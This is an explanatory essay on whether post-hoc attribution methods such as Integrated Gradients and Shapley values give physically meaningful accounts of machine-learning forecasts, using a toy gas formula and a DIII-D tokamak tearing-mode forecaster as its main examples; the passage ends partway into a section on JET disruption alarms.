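# Whether post-hoc explanations of machine-learning forecasts are physically meaningful

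## Forecasts from many instruments and how they are explained

Machine-learning models now forecast storms, solar flares, aftershocks and the sudden loss of a fusion plasma. A forecaster here is a trained model that maps present and past measurements, often from many instruments, to a future event or state. Its output may be a single probability or a complete map of wind and temperature several days ahead. The model learns the rule connecting inputs to outputs from past records. Training adjusts its parameters, which number in the millions in a large network, until its outputs match those records, and the resulting rule is usually too big for anyone to read.

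A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. In the physical sciences it usually consists of a score for each input, such as how much humidity or wind contributed to a storm warning. Researchers compare the scores with what they already know about the atmosphere or the plasma, and when the two agree, they tend to conclude that the model has picked up real physics. They may be right, but agreement alone does not establish it, because the explanation could be wrong about the model or the model could be wrong about the world.

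### What counts as an input

Explanations score a forecaster's inputs, which are seldom raw measurements. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) built a forecaster for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego (tokamaks confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field). The forecaster uses 42 numbers for each 20-millisecond step. Five describe how operators run the machine: the power of two heating systems, the torque from one of them, the plasma current and the magnetic field. Reconstruction software produces the other 37.

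Fusion researchers call the instruments that measure the plasma diagnostics. One diagnostic measures electron temperature by firing laser pulses into the machine and recording the light that the electrons scatter. Hotter electrons spread the light over a wider range of colours, so after calibration the width of the spectrum gives the temperature at a number of points. RTCAKENN, a neural network that reproduces the results of a reconstruction code in real time, then combines data from several diagnostics into profiles, which are curves running from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Principal component analysis compresses each profile by writing it as an average shape plus a weighted sum of standard shapes. The forecaster receives only four weights per profile, so seven profiles give 28 inputs. Nine more inputs, such as the plasma's volume and elongation, come from a separate magnetic reconstruction.

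A high score for "core electron temperature" therefore describes how one neural network uses the output of another. If the reconstruction has a systematic error that correlates with instability, the forecaster can come to depend on that error. One instrument can also supply several inputs. The scattered laser light yields both density and temperature, and the forecaster also receives a separate pressure profile, although pressure, as Farre-Kaga and colleagues note, is the product of the two.

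Most machine-learning weather models train on gridded records of past weather. Weather centres make these records by data assimilation, in which software blends observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model to fill every grid cell, including cells over open ocean where no instrument took a reading. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper from the company Eviden hosted by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), points out that an explanation of AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, therefore refers to variables on that grid. An explanation of a model that reads observations directly refers to what the instruments record, such as the radiance that reaches a satellite, which makes it easier to work out what a given instrument adds to the forecast. But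 a satellite radiance often depends on temperature and humidity through a deep layer of air, so a score for it is further from the terms in which a meteorologist thinks.

### Why operators and regulators ask for explanations

Mahendran and colleagues say the newest learned weather models match or beat the best physics-based ones on most relevant variables, but they are mainly concerned with whether people can trust the learned models. After a poor forecast, a weather service wants to know why it went wrong. Agencies that pay for satellites and buoys want to know how much each one reduces forecast error. The white paper warns against setting budgets by these scores alone, however, because one prediction can have several explanations. A climate researcher may want to know why a model predicts a drought in a particular region.

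Staff who find a rainfall bias in a physics-based model can examine the terms that govern moisture, which a learned model lacks. This contrast is easy to overstate because, as Mahendran and colleagues concede, modern physics-based systems have also become hard to follow and rely in places on tuned parameters. In fusion, the demand for explanations comes from control. Farre-Kaga and colleagues say a key requirement for future power plants is that engineers can trace the cause of each control action to observations in the plasma.

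The EU's AI Act makes part of this demand a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation that deploys it to interpret its output. The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to supply information that helps explain that output. *Article 14* adds that the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to override it. Neither duty applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that fall under other EU safety law. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in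 force since 27 July 2026 moved the first date from 2 August 2026.

Many systems that make physical forecasts will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples class a system that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water as high-risk, but exclude systems that forecast energy demand or short-term imbalances in the electricity grid. Mahendran and colleagues write that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because weather warnings are a matter for sovereign states. Where the duties do apply, neither article names an explanation method or sets a test of whether an explanation is correct. Nuclear specialists have been more cautious. A project report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD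 NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

### Sensitivities and attributions

The main methods are easiest to compare on a formula that anyone can check by hand. Suppose a model computes the pressure of a gas as density times temperature, in units that make the physical constant equal to one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2.$$

At density 2 and temperature 3 the output is 6. Some methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare with the actual one. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

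Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, set out the general formulas in a common notation. Each formula applies to a single number, so the user of a model that produces maps must first choose a number to explain, such as the mean rainfall over a region. A different choice can lead to a different explanation.

Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a small change in one input, that is, the gradient:

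$$A_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the product of density and temperature, the derivative with respect to density is the temperature, and the derivative with respect to temperature is the density, so the sensitivities are (3, 2). Raising the density by 0.01 therefore raises the pressure by 0.03. The calculation needs no baseline, and weather scientists have long done the same one for physics-based models using an adjoint. The two sensitivities do not add up to 6, nor do they need to. They have different units, pressure per unit of density and pressure per unit of temperature, so the larger number does not mean that density is more important. Comparing them requires putting both inputs on a common scale, usually by measuring each in units of its typical spread in the data.

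An attribution gives each input a share of the difference between the forecast and a reference forecast. Input×Gradient is the simplest:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Input×Gradient is exact in a linear model, because weight times input is what each input adds. For the product of density and temperature, it gives 2 × 3 = 6 for density and 3 × 2 = 6 for temperature, a total of 12, which is twice the output. The method extends the slope at (2, 3) in a straight line back to zero, but the slope with respect to density is 3 only while the temperature stays at 3, and it shrinks as the temperature falls. Setting either density or temperature to zero would remove the whole pressure, and Input×Gradient credits the full 6 to each.

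The zero in this method is easy to overlook because users don't choose it. Modellers often standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean, so zero represents the average state of the system. An input close to its average then gets a score close to zero, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a neural network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron distributes its score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the scores reach the inputs. If a neuron with a score of 3 received contributions of +4 and −1, the basic rule sends back +4 and −1. A popular alternative, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions and sends back 3 and 0. That can suit a classifier, where the user wants the evidence for a class. Higgs and colleagues are more wary of it for explaining forecasts of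 quantities, because weather and climate reflect a balance between opposing tendencies and the rule drops one side.

The total should stay the same from layer to layer, but the network's bias terms, which are constants, absorb part of it. For networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive sums and set negative ones to zero, the basic rule is equivalent to Input×Gradient. A network of this kind that closely reproduced the pressure formula and its slopes would therefore again score density and temperature at about (6, 6), and the bias terms would absorb the remaining −6.

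Integrated Gradients gets rid of the overshoot. It takes the gradient at every point on a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, where Input×Gradient takes it only at the end:

$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the state is (2α, 3α) and the gradient is (3α, 2α), with α running from 0 to 1. The average gradient is (1.5, 1). Multiplying its components by the distances covered, 2 and 3, gives a score of 3 for each input. The scores add up to 6, and for any smooth model they add up to the difference between the two outputs, $f(x) - f(x')$.

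The Shapley value arrives at the same total without any gradient. It comes from game theory, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. An input's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all subsets $S$ of the other inputs:

$$A_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $f_S(x)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Switching density from its baseline to its actual value takes the output from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(2,0) = 0$ when temperature is at its baseline, and from $f(0,3) = 0$ to $f(2,3) = 6$ when temperature is at its actual value. Density's attribution is the average of these two changes, 3, and the same steps give 3 for temperature.

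Density and temperature enter the formula in the same way, so the two methods agree. If the density is squared, so that $f = x_1^2 x_2$ and the output is 12, Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4) and the Shapley value gives (6, 6). Both calculations are correct. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path, along which the squared density accounts for twice as much of the rise as temperature does. The Shapley calculation only switches each input fully on or fully off, and the output is zero with either one off. Both methods' results also depend on the baseline. Higgs and colleagues note that the methods are guaranteed to agree only for models in which the effects of the inputs add up, although earlier climate studies that used the same baseline for both found almost identical results.

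Calculating an exact Shapley value for one of the DIII-D forecaster's 42 inputs requires a term for every subset of the other 41, or about 2.2 trillion (2⁴¹) terms. SHAP is the family of methods that make the calculation practical. Some sample the subsets, and one, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. Many SHAP calculations also replace the single baseline with a set of recorded states and average over them. To rank inputs over a whole data set, researchers commonly average the absolute scores from many forecasts. This ranking does not show direction, so an input that raises the forecast half the time and lowers it the other half can rank the same as one that always raises it.

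To get (3, 3), the Shapley calculation also had to run the model at (2, 0), a gas with density but no temperature, and at (0, 3), a temperature with no gas. These are unphysical inputs, combinations of values that the real system does not produce. The exact formula still works for such inputs, but a trained model has no data there and its output can be almost anything. Suppose a model agrees with the formula at every state that real gases reach, but returns 2 instead of 0 at (2, 0). Its forecasts are as good as before, but the Shapley value of density rises from 3 to 4 and that of temperature falls from 3 to 2.

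Integrated Gradients has a milder form of the same problem, since the baseline and parts of the path can lie outside the states that the system visits. The plain gradient is evaluated at the actual state, but it describes the effect of a small change in one input with all others fixed, which may never occur in nature.

### Three questions in one phrase

Authors discuss these methods using the terms "interpretability" and "explainability", but they define them in incompatible ways, so the terms are little help in deciding what a score establishes. Higgs and colleagues call a model interpretable to the degree that people can understand it directly, and explainable to the degree that post-hoc methods make it roughly understandable. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) instead use interpretability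 to refer to a model's structure, and explainability to refer to the link between what someone has inferred from the model and existing knowledge of the field.

A table of Shapley values counts as explainability under the definitions of Higgs and colleagues. Under those of Gambhir and colleagues, it is an interpretability metric that contributes to explainability only once somebody connects it with, for example, plasma physics. Gambhir and colleagues also argue that no model is explainable without being at least partly interpretable. This would be an odd claim under the Higgs definitions, since post-hoc methods are meant for models that people cannot interpret directly.

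It is more useful to ask what would have to be true for an explanation to be "physically meaningful". There are three candidates:

- Faithfulness: the explanation describes how the model itself produces its output.
- Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what domain experts expect.
- Physical fidelity: the model's dependence on its inputs matches that of the physical system.

Faithfulness and plausibility are properties of an explanation, while physical fidelity is a property of the model, whether or not anyone explains it. Any one of the three can hold without the other two, but writers easily confuse them. Higgs (2026), in a post for weather researchers, asks how anyone can know that a model's internal logic is "physically sensible and aligns with domain knowledge", which are two different conditions.

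In the gas example, if every gas in the training data happened to have a temperature 1.5 times its density, a model could learn $1.5\,x_1^2$, never use the temperature, and still be exactly right on every training example. At (2, 3) it returns 6, and Integrated Gradients from zero attributes 6 to density and 0 to temperature. This explanation is faithful to the model, but no physicist would find it plausible. The model also lacks physical fidelity, because if the gas is heated to 4 at the same density, the true pressure rises to 8 while the model still returns 6.

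A different version of the Shapley value infers a missing input from the known ones instead of setting it to the baseline. In these data either input determines the other, so knowing one is enough to recover the same model's output of 6. If the output with neither known still counts as 0, the credit splits into (3, 3). A physicist would approve, since the correct formula receives the same scores, but the model has not improved and still does not use temperature at all. The split is defensible as a description of the data, in which temperature does carry the information, but it is false as a description of the model.

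Physical fidelity can occur without the other two. Suppose a model perfectly forecasts the reading of a pressure gauge whose needle cannot go past 4, so that $f$ is the smaller of $x_1 x_2$ and 4. At (2, 3) the reading is 4 and the gradient is (0, 0), because small changes in the inputs leave the needle at 4. The zeros are correct as sensitivities, but a user who takes them for contributions will conclude that neither density nor temperature had anything to do with the reading. That conclusion misdescribes the model, and a physicist would find it absurd. Higgs and colleagues list this problem, known as saturation, among the reasons for using Integrated Gradients, which gives (2, 2) from a zero baseline.

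Plausibility is the most used criterion in practice because it needs only an expert and a plot, but it is weak evidence for anything else. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation may fit a scientist's prior understanding without reflecting how the model works. Competent experts can also disagree about what looks reasonable. If a model had found a real effect that nobody knew about, an expert who trusted only familiar patterns would reject a faithful explanation of it because it looked wrong.

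Experiments on the model can test faithfulness. The usual test alters high-scoring and low-scoring inputs separately and checks whether altering the high-scoring ones changes the output more. But in physical data, temperature, wind and humidity vary together, so changing one alone produces unphysical inputs. Higgs and colleagues suggest altering physically coherent groups of variables together.

Establishing that an explanation is physically faithful requires evidence from outside the model and its data: governing equations, a trusted simulation, or an experiment that changes the input and observes the real system. Forecast accuracy is not enough, because the model that left out temperature made no errors on the data it was fitted to.

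What a user needs from the scores depends on how they will use them. A developer who wants to know why a forecast failed needs only scores that are faithful to the model. A tokamak operator who cools the core because an explanation attributed the risk to temperature is changing the plasma itself, so the model must also be right about how the plasma will respond. Gambhir and colleagues advise choosing the intervention before computing any Shapley values, to avoid confirmation bias, and skipping the calculation if no decision would depend on the result.

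## Predicting tearing modes in the DIII-D tokamak

The magnetic field lines in a tokamak spiral around the ring on nested surfaces. Heat moves quickly along a line and slowly from one surface to the next, so the centre can be far hotter than the edge. How tightly the lines spiral varies with depth. Physicists measure this with the safety factor, q, which is the number of times a line goes the long way around the ring for each time it goes the short way. On some surfaces a line closes on itself after a few turns, and tearing modes occur on these surfaces (Benjamin, 2025). The 2/1 tearing mode occurs where q equals 2, so a line closes after two turns the long way and one the short way.

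During a tearing mode, field lines on such a surface break and reconnect into a separate bundle called a magnetic island. Heat crosses the island easily, and the pressure inside it evens out. A pressure gradient drives part of the plasma's electric current, called the bootstrap current. This current disappears where the pressure is even, and its loss helps the island grow. Tearing modes let heat escape from the plasma faster, and Akcay, Olofsson and colleagues (2026) call them a primary trigger of disruptions, the sudden collapses that can damage a machine. In *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues write that the ITER project, which is building an international tokamak in France, considers techniques for controlling tearing modes essential.

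Theorists have an equation for how a magnetic island grows, but its free parameters make it hard to use for predicting what a particular plasma will do. Hiro Farre-Kaga and colleagues see learned models as an opportunity, because if a network predicts tearing modes better than theory can, an explanation of the network might contain physics that theorists lack. Farre-Kaga said in AIP's *Peering inside the machine learning black box for fusion experiments* (2026) that the group wants to extract as much information from such models as it can. Explaining a black box also has a practical advantage over replacing it. Networks that people can read directly often need a restricted design, which can reduce accuracy, whereas Shapley values work for any model.

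### A forecast of the time to onset

Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained their forecaster on 677,494 time steps from 6,050 DIII-D shots. A shot is one plasma pulse, lasting a few seconds. A tearing mode with n = 1 appeared in 1,476 of the shots, where n is the second number in a mode's name. The group labeled the shots using magnetic sensor data. A shot counted as unstable if n = 1 fluctuations stayed above 12 gauss for 50 milliseconds, and the onset was when the fluctuations first reached a tenth of their peak. The group kept these fluctuation signals out of the inputs because the model could have inferred the label directly from them. It also withheld the time elapsed in the shot, because some types of plasma tend to tear at a particular time.

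Shots without a tearing mode are hard to use for training because if operators ramp a plasma down after four seconds, nobody knows whether a tearing mode would have appeared at five. Farre-Kaga and colleagues handled this with survival regression, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each time step, training uses the time left until the record ends and whether it ended in a tearing mode. A moment one second before the end of a stable shot then counts only as evidence of at least one more second of stability.

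The network turns the inputs $x$ into a few probability distributions for the onset time $T$, and a weighted sum of them gives the forecast:

$$P(T \le h \mid x) = 1 - \sum_k w_k(x)\, S_k(h \mid x).$$

Here $S_k$ is the probability, under distribution $k$, that the plasma is still stable after a time $h$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. The group set $h$ to one second. The forecast assumes that operators don't change the machine's settings during that second.

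The version that ran on DIII-D takes the 42 inputs described earlier. Compressing each profile to four weights loses very little information, since the weights reproduce the profiles with an R² of 0.9991. The forecaster has an AUROC of 0.85, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unstable case above a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. At an alarm threshold of 20%, the forecaster gave more than half a second's warning of most tearing modes. The group measured warning time from the last threshold crossing before onset, which is stricter than measuring from the first, and counted any alarm in the final 100 milliseconds as a miss.

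### Eleven shots with steerable heating

The experiment used a high-performance type of plasma in which the lowest value of q is higher than usual. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) identifies the 2/1 mode as the most common tearing mode in this type of plasma. Three gyrotrons, which are powerful microwave sources, heated the electrons. Electrons absorb the microwaves only where they circle the field lines at the matching frequency, so a steerable mirror can place the heating at a chosen depth. The microwaves also drove a current where they were absorbed, and a current at the q = 2 surface can replace the bootstrap current that an island loses.

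By default, the gyrotrons drove current off-centre in the plasma to maintain the desired conditions. When the forecast probability passed 10%, the controller turned one gyrotron's beam towards the q = 2 surface, and it did the same with a second at 20% and a third at 30%. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controller smoothed the probability so that one bad reading would not move the steering mirrors. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) reports that everything else operators can adjust stayed constant in these controlled shots.

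The session ran from shot 199597 to shot 199607. In the first shot, an uncontrolled reference, the forecast crossed the threshold at 2.3 seconds and a tearing mode appeared at 2.7 seconds. The next two shots also developed tearing modes, as forecast. Two shots with extra microwave power stayed stable, as forecast. In the last three shots, the group repeated the unstable conditions. After the forecaster triggered the alarm, the gyrotrons turned to the q = 2 surface, and Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that no tearing mode followed.

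The forecaster failed in shots 199602 and 199603, which ran at a lower plasma current. In both, n = 3 modes appeared and triggered n = 1 tearing modes. Earlier work on DIII-D had found that islands rotating at similar speeds exchange energy, and that a harmless island can trigger a disruptive one this way, Newswise reported. Islands with a higher n barely flatten the profiles, so they left little trace in the forecaster's inputs. The group reports a success rate of 82%, or nine of 11 shots, but its shot-by-shot account omits shot 199604.

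Some of those nine successes are clearer than others. If the model forecasts a tearing mode and one appears, the forecast was right. If the alarm sounds, the gyrotrons move and no mode appears, either the steering prevented the mode or the alarm was false. The main evidence for the steering is the comparison with the first three shots. If the two groups of three differed only in the steering, and the steering did nothing, a split this clean would still occur by chance one time in 20. The stable group also came last, so a slow change in the machine during the session could have helped. The suppression may also have been less complete than the summary implies. Chen, Bouchiat and colleagues (2026), in *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements*, ran separate software on the final shot, and it flagged renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds. Still, driving current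 at the q = 2 surface is an established remedy with a known mechanism, so the six shots are reasonable evidence that the scheme worked.

### Shapley values for a second forecaster

Farre-Kaga and colleagues computed all the published Shapley values for a second network, not for the forecaster that steered the gyrotrons. They trained this network on the same shots but only on the seven profiles. It reads each profile in full, at 33 points, which gives it 231 inputs, and its AUROC is 0.82. They dropped the other inputs because normalised pressure, heating power and some shape parameters had consistently large Shapley values in the original model and obscured the effect of the profiles. Using full profiles also lets each Shapley value refer to a place in the plasma, which a value for a compressed weight does not.

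As a baseline, the group used the 11 shots themselves. A time step's Shapley values therefore add up to the difference between its forecast and the average forecast over the session, and a value of 0.1 means that an input adds ten percentage points to the tearing probability. With all of DIII-D's shots as the baseline, the high pressure that these 11 had in common would have dominated every explanation. The narrower choice has a cost, because anything that hardly varied during the session gets a small score however much it matters physically. Farre-Kaga and colleagues suggest that this is why the current and q profiles scored low. (A later section takes up the choice of baseline in general.)

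In the reference shot, they compared a stable moment at 1.6 seconds with one at 2.64 seconds, just before the tearing mode. By the later moment, the electron temperature had risen and its total score had gone up by 0.15. The core was rotating faster, and the rotation profile's score had gone down by 0.10. From this they infer that high core electron temperature was the main cause of the tearing mode. Even if the scores are accepted, "core" is doubtful for this shot, since by their own description the increase was strongest further out.

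For the controlled shot 199606, the researchers compared a moment before the steered beams had driven much current at q = 2 with one after. The extra current scored as slightly stabilising. The fall in density, which is common under microwave heating, also scored as stabilising, while the small rise in electron temperature scored as slightly destabilising. The q profile's score moved 0.06 towards instability, which the group takes as a sign that the plasma was drifting towards dangerous conditions while the other changes kept it stable.

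The group then ranked regions of each profile by their average absolute score over the whole session, and core electron temperature came first. The table sorts the main findings by how Farre-Kaga and colleagues relate them to earlier physics.

| Feature, when higher | Forecast risk | Relation to earlier physics |
|---|---|---|
| Core electron temperature | Rises | Agrees: higher temperature and pressure make tearing more likely |
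| Core and off-axis rotation | Mostly falls | Agrees: strong flows suppress large-scale instabilities |
| Edge rotation | Rises slightly | Agrees with a study of several machines in which the rotation gradient mattered |
| Electron density | Changes little | Agrees with theoretical work |
| Edge electron and ion temperature | Falls | New hypothesis: flatter temperature profiles are safer |
| Core ion temperature | Flat from 2 to 3.5 keV, then a steep rise | New hypothesis: a higher ratio of electron to ion temperature is safer |
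| Off-axis ion temperature | Falls | New hypothesis: heating beams aimed off-axis would help |

(One keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees.)

The agreements make the explanation plausible, but they are weaker evidence that it is correct. A hot, fast-rotating core is correlated with many other conditions in a tokamak, so a model could get the sign of an effect right for the wrong reason. The group seems to have become more careful about this. Farre-Kaga and colleagues wrote in the February 2025 preprint that the analysis "validated" known physics, but changed this to "agrees with" in the published version.

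The hypotheses are more useful because somebody could act on them, but they are also less settled. In the preprint, risk rose linearly with core electron temperature and exponentially with core ion temperature. The published version fits exponentials to both, with growth rates of 0.58 and 0.82 per keV, so the curves now differ only in steepness, and it describes them as a guide to the eye. Adding electron heating would raise the ratio of electron to ion temperature, as suggested, but it may also raise core electron temperature, the feature ranked most dangerous. The advice makes sense only if operators cut ion heating at the same time.

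The findings on rotation are the least consistent. The abstract names "rotation peaking", meaning a core that spins much faster than the edge, as one of the two main influences on stability. But in an appendix, Farre-Kaga and colleagues compare the difference between core and edge rotation in shot 199606 with the difference between their scores, and conclude that rotation shear is not important in this type of plasma. High core rotation could still affect stability even if the rotation gradient does not, but "peaking" would then be the wrong word for that effect.

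### What the experiment validated

The DIII-D experiment showed that the forecaster's alarms held up on new shots and that steering in response to them was followed by stability. Neither result depends on the Shapley values. The group computed those afterwards from the same 11 shots, and no operator used them to choose a setting. The results therefore don't validate the interpretation framework, although the abstract describes it as "validated through a dedicated DIII-D TM avoidance experiment" (TM stands for tearing mode).

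Good forecasts are not indirect evidence for the attributions either. In the gas example earlier, changing the model's output at a single impossible state shifted the Shapley values without altering any real forecast. A network with 231 inputs has many more impossible states where this could happen. The session also tested the network near the limits of its training data, which contained similar plasmas but none with real-time steering.

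The steering changed electron temperature, current and density together, so it could not show whether the attributions were right. Any of the three, or their combination, could have kept the plasma stable. The two shots with extra microwave power received more electron heating and also stayed stable, which is surprising at first because electron temperature ranked highest in the attributions. This need not contradict the attributions, because the extra power also drove current and may have gone in away from the core, and the shots do not separate these effects from that of the heating.

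Switching models adds another gap. The second model's AUROC is 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the original. Farre-Kaga and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for their purpose, which is reasonable for studying profiles. But two models can rank plasmas almost equally well while relying on different inputs. These two are known to do so, because the original gave large scores to normalised pressure and heating power, which the second never receives. Much of that information survives in the profiles, and when the second model recovers it from them, the profiles receive some of the importance that the original assigned to other inputs. An operator therefore cannot use the scores to determine why a gyrotron moved, even though the group proposes tracing control actions to their causes as the use for power plants.

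Farre-Kaga and colleagues left the heating settings out of the inputs on the grounds that heating affects stability only indirectly, by changing the profiles. They write that this makes it possible to study the profiles' "true impact", but that holds only if the profiles in the inputs capture all of heating's effects on stability. The group acknowledges that the inputs omit fast ions from the heating beams, which may stabilise the plasma. If more beam power brings both more fast ions and hotter ions off-axis, the network could use the ion temperature as a stand-in for the fast ions. The Shapley value would then accurately describe how the network uses ion temperature but would be wrong as advice about temperature.

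The authors warn about correlated inputs. All the profiles in a tokamak vary together, and pressure is nearly redundant once density and temperature are known. They recommend removing such inputs before future analyses, but the pressure profile is still among the seven used here. When a Shapley calculation replaces the core temperature but keeps the pressure and density, it gives the network an unphysical input. The section on solar flares explains how this affects the scores. The safest reading here is that the network associates a hot, high-pressure core with a higher risk of tearing modes. It is much less certain how much of that association is due to the electron temperature in particular.

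To produce error bars, the group recomputed the Shapley values 100 times, each time drawing a new baseline at random from the session's data, and found mostly small variations. This shows that the values do not depend much on which moments are in the baseline. The paper does not report whether a second network, trained to the same accuracy from a different random start, would produce the same ranking, although checking this would take little computation.

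The inputs may also describe the beginnings of the tearing mode rather than a cause of it. In the reference shot, Chen and colleagues' software flagged oscillations in the core at 2.0 seconds, 0.7 seconds before the onset. They call this consistent with the high Shapley values for the core. This is weak support, because fluctuations are not the same as a high temperature, and the forecaster never received the fluctuations. If anything, the early oscillations raise the possibility that the forecaster is partly detecting a mode that has already begun to alter the profiles. The labels date the onset to when the mode reaches a tenth of its peak amplitude, so a small mode can exist before then. Such a warning would still be useful to an operator, but an explanation of it would describe the mode's early effects rather than its cause.

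Retellings of the result tend to omit these qualifications. In the abstract of the talk *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein (2026) credits Shapley analysis with showing "a direct connection" between tearing stability and the shapes of the electron temperature, rotation and q profiles. In the published paper, the q profile had little influence on the forecast for the reference shot, and in the controlled shot the two versions of the q profile were too similar for the authors to draw conclusions about shape.

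### How to test an attribution directly

Research on another type of DIII-D plasma, designed to mimic ITER's standard operation, shows how a proposed cause can be tested. *Root Cause of Disruptive NTMs in DIII-D ITER Baseline Scenario Plasma* traces most disruptive 2/1 modes there to a flattening of the rotation profile. *Tearing Stable Stationary ITER Baseline Operation in DIII-D* explains the link with simulations in which the threshold for an island to grow falls sixfold when the difference in rotation is lost. It also reports that experimenters fed neutral gas into the plasma to preserve this difference, and the plasmas ran without disruptive 2/1 modes. Gas does more than change rotation, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of rotation. Still, the experimenters acted on a proposed cause and got the predicted result, whereas no Shapley value from the 11 shots has been tested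 in a comparable way.

The equipment for such a test now exists. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the mirrors and power of all the gyrotrons in real time to match a chosen heating profile. To test the claim about core electron temperature, experimenters could run one set of shots with the heating in the core and another with the same total power further out. They would have to use the beams and gas supply to keep rotation, density and ion temperature as equal as possible. The driven current would complicate the comparison, but operators can set its direction between shots by changing an angle. Pairs of shots with the same heating and opposite currents would show how much of any effect comes from the current.

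Before the session, the group would need to feed the planned profiles to the network and record how much the tearing probability should change, and how much of that change the Shapley values assign to core electron temperature. If tearing modes became more frequent by about the predicted amount when only that temperature rose, the attribution would have passed a test it could have failed. The proposal to aim beams off-axis is easier to try but harder to interpret. Success would be useful to operators, but it would not show that ion temperature was responsible, because off-axis beams also change the rotation and the fast ions.

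Calculations could narrow down the possible explanations before any experiment on the tokamak. *Integrated modeling of advanced tokamaks for tearing mode avoidance on DIII-D* (2025) varies the local gradients of current and pressure in a physics model and computes where tearing modes should start, and its results are compatible with a database of observed onsets. The group could vary the same gradients in the network's inputs and compare the two responses. Checking whether the scores are faithful to the network that steered the gyrotrons is a separate task that requires no experiment. It would be enough to change the temperature, density and pressure inputs together, in physically consistent ways, and see whether that network's alarms respond as the scores imply.

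A proper test of the attributed effects would take many more than 11 shots. Tearing modes in the ITER-like plasmas appear to start at random, at a constant rate, so two identical shots can end differently. Three shots with a remedy and three without it might be enough to detect a benefit if the remedy nearly always works, as the steering appeared to, but most of the attributed effects are far smaller.

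## Disruption alarms in the JET, J-TEXT and EAST tokamaks

A tearing mode is often one step towards a disruption. *eXplainable artificial intelligence applied to algorithms for disruption prediction in tokamak devices* (Bonalumi, Aymerich and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical sequence. Impurities enter the plasma and radiate its energy away, the temperature profile changes shape, and a 2/1 magnetic island forms. The island rotates with the plasma at first, but drag slows it as it grows until it locks in place. The plasma current then collapses, which puts strong electromagnetic forces on the metal vessel and can produce beams of very fast "runaway" electrons that damage the wall. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) cites a survey that found disruptions in 3–4% of routine shots at JET, a large European tokamak in England.

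How early an alarm must come depends on what operators can do with it. J-TEXT, a small tokamak in Wuhan, has an injector that can fire material into the plasma within 10 milliseconds to reduce the damage from a disruption, so its researchers count any alarm that comes less than 10 milliseconds before the disruption as a miss. For EAST, a larger machine in Hefei, they require 30 milliseconds. Shutting a plasma down gracefully requires 50 to 100 milliseconds of warning, according to Gupta.

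Recent forecasters do well on shots like those they trained on. *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined camera images with 11 other signals from EAST. Its model predicted all 24 disruptions in the test set at least 10 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms on two of 73 stable shots. On 668 further shots, it predicted 94.5% of disruptions and raised false alarms on 10.9% of stable shots.

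### Heat maps of a network at JET

Bonalumi and colleagues sought to explain an existing convolutional network. Its input is an image with 132 rows, one for each line of sight (54 for density, 54 for electron temperature and 24 for radiation), and the other axis covers 200 milliseconds. Two single-valued signals enter partway through the network, one describing how concentrated the plasma current is in the core and the other detecting a locked mode. The network learned only to distinguish images of shots that ended normally from images taken shortly before a disruption.

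The group then chose 87 shots from the network's training and test data. In every disruptive shot, the disruption followed either edge cooling, where the temperature collapses at the outside of the plasma, or temperature hollowing, where the centre cools, often because impurities have accumulated there. Shots with hollowing followed by edge cooling counted as hollowing. The training labels did not distinguish between the two, and the researchers timed each event with a different temperature instrument from the one that supplies the network's input.

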